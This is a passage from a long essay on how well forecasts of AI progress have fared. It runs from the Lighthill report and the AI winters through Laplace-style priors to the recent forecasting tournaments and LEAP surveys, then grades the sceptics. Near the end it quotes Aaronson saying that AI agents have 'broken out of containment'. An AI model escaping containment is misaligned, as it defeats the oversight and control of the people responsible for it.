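In the main collection of forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, which contradicts the familiar joke that experts kept promising it every few years. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. McCarthy said in 1977 that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take between five and 500 years.

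### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

Funders had begun to lose confidence by then. In 1966 an American scientific panel reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government stopped funding machine translation research. The panel was right about the near future, but machines now translate such text routinely.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and delivered his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year with replies from four other scientists, in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them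 that consisted largely of building robots. He saw some respectable progress in the first two but little reason to fund the bridge, which included most work on general machine intelligence.

His main technical objection, the combinatorial explosion, was a fair criticism of the methods of the time. If a program has ten options at each step, it faces ten billion possible paths after ten steps, so a method that solves a toy puzzle can be useless on a real problem. He wrote that in theorem proving this growth rapidly cancelled out the gains from faster computers.

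However, Lighthill was not quite as neutral as he appeared. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered him from the start. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds to stop funding one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. Agar also found that Lighthill's three-part division of AI closely resembles one that Michie had made for the same council years earlier. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, remarked that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and did not refer to any specific papers. Lighthill also wrongly predicted that researchers would abandon the bridge within 25 years.

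Lighthill's survey led the academic establishment to lose confidence in British AI for almost a decade, and the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, money for basic research also became scarcer, but failed promises were only part of the reason. Congress feared that the military had too much influence over universities, and it barred ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for much of the research in AI, from funding work without a direct military use.

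Haigh disputes the common view that the years from 1974 to 1980 were the first "AI winter", a period of falling funding and interest. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, growing much faster than computer science as a whole. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and the elite laboratories probably did suffer. But the founders' broken promises did not bring the whole field to a halt, contrary to the usual account.

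The winter of the late 1980s was more severe and followed a different kind of hype. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. The first big success, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts the collapse that followed. Muehlhauser's impression is that this boom was about useful narrow products, not human-level AI, so its collapse is poor evidence about forecasts of AGI.

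In 1984, when the boom was near its peak, AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel to warn their colleagues against promising too much. One of them, Patrick Winston, had said in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace such anecdotes with data. They took 95 dated forecasts from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

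The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The favourite answer, if there was one, was about twenty years. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). Twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work sound important but too far away for anyone to check soon. But about two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside that range, so saying that AI is always twenty years away is an exaggeration.

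The data did not support the Maes-Garreau law, a more cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the forecasters, and only 12 of those had predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their expected death. An edited version of the database, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, shows almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how many years away they thought AI was.

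Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012. Their time horizons looked much like those of the whole set, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer forecasts probably had the same errors. AI Impacts found a flaw in this inference. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 people divided their forecasts equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By the end of 2010, the ten-year forecasts from all three years would have failed, along with the twenty-year forecasts from two of them and the thirty-year forecasts from one. Half of the failures would be ten-year forecasts, although those make up only a third of the total. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest, even if people's forecasting habits haven't changed. If the horizons look the same, the newer forecasts must differ from the old ones, or the sample of fifteen is too small to tell.

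A direct comparison supports Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion more strongly. AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which is odd if forecasters were learning from events. But all six forecasts made before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If they came from the same distribution as the rest, the chance of that would be less than 2%.

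Muehlhauser objects that the forecasters were not a varied group. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey medians and other unsuitable entries from the database and added some missing forecasts, which left 65. Of these, 46, or about 70%, came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were by futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, many through the same mailing lists. The other 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, including one with Legg. People who volunteer a forecast also tend to have exciting things to say. AI Impacts roughly estimates that people who make public statements predict human-level AI about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. The database is therefore a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed.

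### "They were always wrong"

A critic who concludes from this record that today's forecasters are wrong has to assume that old and new forecasts belong to one reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate. The critic also has to assume that the old failures were independent of one another and that the evidence has not changed much since then.

The conclusion to draw from the failed forecasts depends largely on the choice of reference class. Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed. But Haigh points out that people in the same era were also too optimistic about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed those predictions. Someone who counts AGI as another ambitious computing project should therefore expect it to arrive, but later than predicted. The historical record does not settle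 which reference class is right.

It is harder to argue that the founders' forecasts were independent of one another. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy knew one another, ran the leading laboratories and all tried to write down the rules of thought for a computer to follow. Many of their generation also believed that a program that mastered chess would capture the essence of intelligence, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do almost nothing else. If a dozen forecasts relied on the same mistaken idea, their failure is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

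The evidence has also changed greatly. In 1961 Minsky doubted, but did not rule out, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. The Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is about 2.9 million times faster. Forecasters can now test programs that learned from vast amounts of text, whose abilities they could only guess at in the 1960s.

Even if all three assumptions held, "always wrong" would be less damning than it sounds, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can fail. Simon's deadline of 1980 would have passed without success whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2130 or never, so its failure isn't evidence for any of these possibilities over the others. If AGI does arrive, every forecast whose date has passed will still have been wrong the day before. Chess was in a similar position in 1996, when Simon's prediction was 29 years overdue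 and Deep Blue was a year from winning.

The failures do count against the forecasters. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were as well qualified as anybody alive. Armstrong and colleagues suggest they were so confident because computers could already do mathematics that only gifted people had managed, which gave them little reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be much harder. It took decades longer. Armstrong and Sotala add that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and a forecaster of AGI can do neither. The failures are therefore a reason to put less trust in any expert's exact date and to allow for a wider range of both earlier and later dates.

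Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to Simon and Minsky, he might have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce's views, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

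### Seventy years without success

Some people make the historical argument without mentioning any forecaster. They argue that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success, so they probably won't succeed in the next ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much this argument can prove.

He began with the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If all chances from 0 to 1 seem equally likely beforehand, then after N failures the probability that the next trial also fails is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By 2026 there had been 70 failures, which makes it 71/72 for the following year. For ten more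 years of failure the fractions multiply, and nearly everything cancels:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for AGI within ten years.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because Laplace's rule starts from absurdly high odds. It would have given the Dartmouth scientists a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The result also depends on how one divides up time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%.

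His remedy is to base the first year's chance of success on comparable projects. He lists 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years, and considers several other reference classes. From these he settles on a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and stresses that the arguments for it are weak. In the simplest version of the model, a chance that starts at 1 in 300 falls to 1 in 370 after 70 years of failure, and the chance of success within the next ten years is then 10/379, or about 2.6%.

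| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

If the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of research is set at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower the estimated chance of success within ten years only from 3.2% to 2.6%. A very low estimate reached this way therefore comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, since the long record of failure reduces it only slightly. Davidson also concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the near future.

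The record is much better evidence against Laplace's rule itself. The probability of 70 straight failures was 1 in 71 under that rule and 81% under the slower rule, a likelihood ratio of about 57 to 1 in favor of the slower rule. Davidson makes a similar point in the discussion below *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, where some readers still preferred Laplace's rule.

In 2021, his own central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. This was higher than the simple model's estimate, mainly because he also counted researchers' working years and computing power as trials, and both were growing fast. He calculates that the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4% if it has not arrived by the end of 2028.

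None of these numbers take into account what AI systems can do. Davidson excluded this on purpose, to work out what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. That person would give the same answer whether the best AI program played draughts or wrote software.

A count of failures also can't show whether researchers have just had a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish problems that yield to steady work from problems that need a new insight, which nobody can schedule. In 2012 their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and they took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. Seventy years without AGI is a similar hint, but the count would be the same if researchers had found the missing idea last month.

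Someone who starts with a 2.6% probability of AGI within ten years needs evidence from current systems with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to reach an even chance. Someone who starts at 12% needs a ratio of about 7. Programs that pass for human in conversation and write nearly all of one leading company's code are surely much more probable if AGI is ten years away than if it is a hundred. Whether they are 37 times more probable is a matter of judgement, and the founders judged the same question badly for programs that played draughts and proved theorems.

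## How forecasters, researchers and sceptics have scored since 2022

AI's founders rarely attached probabilities to their forecasts, so a grader can do little more than note the dates they missed. Recent forecasts are easier to grade because, since 2021, researchers have asked superforecasters, specialists and volunteers for numbers and fixed the criteria in advance. Many of the questions have now resolved, and most of the people who answered them underestimated the pace of AI progress, which Simon and Minsky had overestimated.

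### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, and they were given 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months. The format rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

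By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Three of these concerned benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY a test of understanding long passages. Another question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

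| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters did well. On the olympiad, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50%. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected the gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

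The experts did less badly every time, though. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio in their favour. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A listener who had started out evenly split between the two groups would then be more than 98% confident in the experts.

But the four results were correlated, because they all depended on how quickly AI models improved at reasoning and reading. Anyone who was right about that had a good chance of being right four times. In the extreme case, everybody believed that progress fast enough for an olympiad gold would also produce the three benchmark scores. The probability of all four results is then the probability of the gold medal, and the ratio is 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and probably nearer the lower figure, because two of the four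 tests are about competition mathematics and the other two are both written exams. That is still a moderate reason to prefer AI experts to superforecasters on questions about AI skills.

The climate questions are a reason to be cautious about experts too. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists in both subjects expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

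Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

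The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. They sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither people who fear extinction nor people who dismiss that fear can cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters agree with them.

More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91) if he doesn't.

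### The same mistake in other contests

The tournament's participants already had evidence that forecasters could underestimate progress on MATH. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on it in June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7%, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023, and the forecasts were again too low.

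Forecasters and researchers all erred in the same direction, but reviewers disagree about who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead ranks the experts below the forecasters.

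An analysis of another Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. They were therefore not uniformly pessimistic about the field.

### Enthusiasts on 2025

Superforecasters are mostly generalists, and people who follow AI closely might forecast it better. Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited its followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 took part, a self-selected group of people enthusiastic or worried about AI. According to Epoch AI, nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) described them as bullish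 on AI's ability to do research engineering.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
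| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and the others were a mix of too high and too low. Late respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which left them much less of the increase to predict.

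They did worst on hacking, where some respondents never extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing alarming scores.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and that even respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion from there. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. The respondents were among the people most optimistic about short-term AI progress, and they still underestimated how much customers would spend.

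Public concern is the only measure in the table that they greatly overestimated. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This fits with polls in which a quarter of voters expect extinction from AI but rank other issues higher. They probably overestimated public concern because they think about AI much more than most people do.

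The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, although three questions judged by one company are thin evidence. The largest error was on weapons. Respondents doubted that a model could give real help to somebody with only basic training, but OpenAI later decided that one could.

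Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The 2022 tournament had a similar result for forecasts of risk. Someone's success at forecasting next year's benchmarks seems to be of little help in judging their date for AGI.

### The LEAP panel

A more representative attempt, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025. It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, together with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the early results as falling "far short" of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement among them and the other half to each expert's uncertainty.

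Newspapers and websites used the panel to contradict company leaders. Gizmodo reported that experts gave only a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days. This was a misreading, and *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, had made it too, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the best description of events. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected colleagues to disagree about it afterwards. Nobody can convert the figure into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how divided each expert expected the panel to be.

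The panel has underestimated AI progress on questions that have clear answers. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. That matched the forecast for 2030, but the score is imprecise because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and one lucky answer is worth nearly seven points.

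In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The starting value on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. More than four-fifths of the growth the experts had expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks.

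The same survey produced the 2050 date for AGI that journalists often quote as LEAP's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that it is conditional. The panel's experts first gave the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median was 80%. Then, supposing that this happens, they gave a date, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional forecast:

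- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

So the date by which the panel gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. To count, AGI must meet LEAP's demanding definition, and a majority of panelists must agree that it has arrived.

Superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than the experts. Their conditional median for AGI is 2047, and they expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Superforecasters who took part in both surveys also raised their rating of how important AI will be by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts. Superforecasters had the worst record on AI in 2022, but they appear to have learned from it and may have mostly stopped making the same mistake, so that record may be a poor reason to dismiss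 their current forecasts.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that the median forecast on Metaculus in 2020 put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, though both dates had slipped by two years over the previous twelve months. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of AGI a poor one.

### Researchers and the Millennium Prize

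AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* records 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. A newspaper reader would probably think of these people as the experts.

AI researchers' long-range forecasts are unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, respondents gave a 50% chance that all of them could be automated by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that did every task better than humans could also do every job. The answers to these two similar questions differ by 69 years, so neither date deserves much weight.

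The outcome is already known for one very hard task in the 2024 survey. Todd reports that the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem of the same kind as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems, which had defeated mathematicians for decades.

Twenty-one months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, because a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows, can make the fluid's motion infinitely violent within a finite time. The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours. Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders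 and Terrors* (2026) puts the computing bill at $15 million or more and says that an OpenAI model verified the 166-page proof in Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

People can still claim some of the credit. The method came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, disputes OpenAI's account of what happened. The dispute makes little difference to grading the forecasts, because LEAP had asked when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems, and by every account it did.

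LEAP's experts had given this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A 10% forecast is not refuted when the event happens, since one such event in ten should happen, and a researcher whose median was 2054 may still have thought 2026 possible. Some people came much closer, and a quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. But the typical forecast had already been too low on the olympiad, MATH, MMLU and LiveCodeBench Pro, so bad luck is a less plausible explanation than it would be for a single surprise.

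The researchers' first survey is the best counter-example. In 2016 they gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found these "just right" overall when compared with events up to the release of ChatGPT. By then AI could write school essays, though it still couldn't fold laundry. The researchers' later forecasts have been less accurate because they were too cautious. 80,000 Hours gives the example of simple Python programs, which AI could write well before the respondents expected. Future forecasts could still err the other way, by expecting progress too soon.

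### Who came closest, and why most were low

In Todd's comparison, company leaders were the most accurate, followed by AI experts, while superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. Superforecasters, for instance, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The ranking is not entirely fair. Superforecasters and experts gave numerical answers to the same questions, while company leaders made their predictions in interviews and essays. A grader has to decide which of those remarks to count. Much of the comparison also concerns mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI did especially well. Questions about household robots might have put the groups in a different order. The finding that most forecasts were too low is better supported than the order of the groups, because it appeared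 in several contests run by different organisers.

Todd's own errors help explain why. As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was bolder than most. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the miss. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd picked a number between the old trend and the new one. The second is that low scores tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

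Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After 30 months it reaches 64%. Someone who saw only the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and added two points every six months would have predicted 12%. Growth has to slow as the score nears 100%, but early on, when most people make their forecasts, the score can seem to be barely rising even if AI systems will soon solve most of the benchmark.

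For tasks like these, the 2022 tournament showed that forecasters should extend the trend before looking for reasons to depart from it. They can't do this for the Millennium Prize, because AI has never solved one of its problems and there is no trend to extend. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of winning the prize by the end of 2027, and explains that a large gap had seemed likely between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

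### The sceptics' record

Well-known sceptics have seldom entered these contests, so grading them means going back to what they wrote and applying the same rules as for Musk or Amodei.

Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the founders' optimism in 1965, was right. Simon had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be chess champion and prove an important new theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Dreyfus argued that none of this would happen by then, and none of it did. He needed some courage to say so, since he taught at MIT among the people he was criticising and recalled that they "dared not be seen having lunch with me". His reasoning was also good. He thought that people act mostly on unconscious know-how, which no programmer could write down as explicit rules, and the rule-based programs of the next two decades ran into difficulties of about that kind.

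Critics have also blamed Dreyfus for a claim he denied making. After he lost a game to a chess program in the 1960s, his opponents treated the defeat as a refutation. Dreyfus complained that he had never said computers would not play chess, only that none yet played it decently. He was wrong, however, to expect AI to reach fixed limits soon. In 2007 he said of the researchers, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." But neural networks learn from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, and networks trained on large amounts of text have since learned much of the informal knowledge that he thought computers could not acquire.

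The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a similar argument about language models in a *New York Times* essay in March 2023. They held that programs such as ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain, or tell the possible from the impossible. For example, they thought such a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people. Current chatbots will explain that John is the one nobody can reason with. The Navier–Stokes proof also establishes that something is possible and gives the reasons line by line. As a prediction of what these systems would be able to do, the essay was wrong. But Chomsky was mainly interested in whether they learn language as children do, which benchmark scores can't settle.

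Marcus has the longest record of the three on recent AI, and it is mixed. His March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that larger neural networks would not be enough and that AI needed to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Three months later, the best score on MATH was about four times what Steinhardt's forecasters had expected. Readers who planned in 2022 for progress to stall were poorly prepared, but the essay can't be given a Brier score because it named no date or test.

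Some of its argument has held up better than its title. Marcus complained that language models make things up, and in September 2026 he still listed that first among the things machines struggle with. OpenAI also checked its Navier–Stokes proof with Lean, which uses the kind of explicit rules he recommends, though neural networks found the proof.

Marcus was right to doubt Musk's forecast for 2025, and he would have won the bet he offered. How much credit he earns depends on whom he is compared with. If Musk's "probably" means 60% and Marcus thought the chance was 2%, then Marcus gave the actual outcome a probability of 98% and Musk gave it 40%, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in Marcus's favour. But plenty of people doubted Musk. An ordinary sceptic who said 5% would have given the actual outcome 95%, so the ratio between Marcus and that sceptic is only about 1.03 to 1.

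By the same arithmetic, Marcus does much worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the kind of progress that came in 2026, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If that means a 1% chance, the Navier–Stokes proof favours LEAP's median expert, who had given it only 10%, over Marcus by 10 to 1. One very confident miss can lower a forecaster's score by more than several safe successes raise it, which is also why company leaders shouldn't say "certain" when they mean "likely".

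Twenty years ago, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the idea of AI taking over the world in his lifetime was fantasy. He now writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of it, was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation, and that "you and I were *wrong* about it".

### The AI effect

Aaronson mainly complains about people who haven't changed their minds. He says sceptics in 2006 would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize Problems. Both have happened, and he says many of the same people now deny that they ever doubted it and name some other feat that would impress them.

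Historians use the term "AI effect" for people's tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. A popular summary is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. When machines learned to play chess, read printed text and recognise speech, observers decided each time that the machine was only computing. The effect distorts track records, because a sceptic who keeps redefining intelligence never has to admit that a prediction was wrong.

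Sometimes the redefinition is justified, though, because a test can turn out to be a worse measure than everybody thought. Deep Blue's victory, for example, showed that chess needed far less general intelligence than the founders' generation had believed.

A sceptic's earlier forecast usually shows which of the two has happened. Suppose someone gave AI a 2% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 because they thought it would take real mathematical insight. If AI then solves one, they may conclude that it has some insight, or that the problem needed less insight than they thought. Either way, they put 98% on the wrong outcome and should say so. They can't consistently claim both that the low forecast was sensible and that the result was never surprising.

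Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake of treating each new skill as a sign that general intelligence has arrived. Simon did so in his 1957 talk. Aaronson comes close when he writes that the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence that futurists have long predicted, "*has already started*". His test is whether the news of late 2026 would have looked like the Singularity to him in 2006. This guards well against shifting standards, but it relies on his memory of conversations twenty years ago. And an AI that proves theorems may still be some way from one that can run a company or a laboratory.

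The best protection against both mistakes is to write the test down beforehand, as Marcus did at the end of 2024. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set out ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. Ordinary people could manage some of them, but others, such as writing a book that deserves a Pulitzer Prize, would take an exceptional person. Judges may well disagree about whether a book meets that standard. But by naming the tasks three years ahead, Marcus gave up the option of later calling them easy.

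## AI 2027, a detailed scenario with changing dates

Marcus's ten challenges are separate questions, and AI could meet one without meeting the others. A scenario forecast instead joins its predictions into one dated story in which each event follows from earlier ones. In the best-known scenario about AI, *AI 2027*, machines take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors have since moved their own predicted dates later, then earlier again.

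### What detail costs

Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable. Suppose a scenario contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty events, it is about 1%.

People tend to find a detailed scenario more probable than a general one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the Soviet Union and the United States. Others estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason, and they gave lower answers, although this had to be at least as probable. A vivid scenario can therefore persuade readers more than it should, even if every part of it is sensible.

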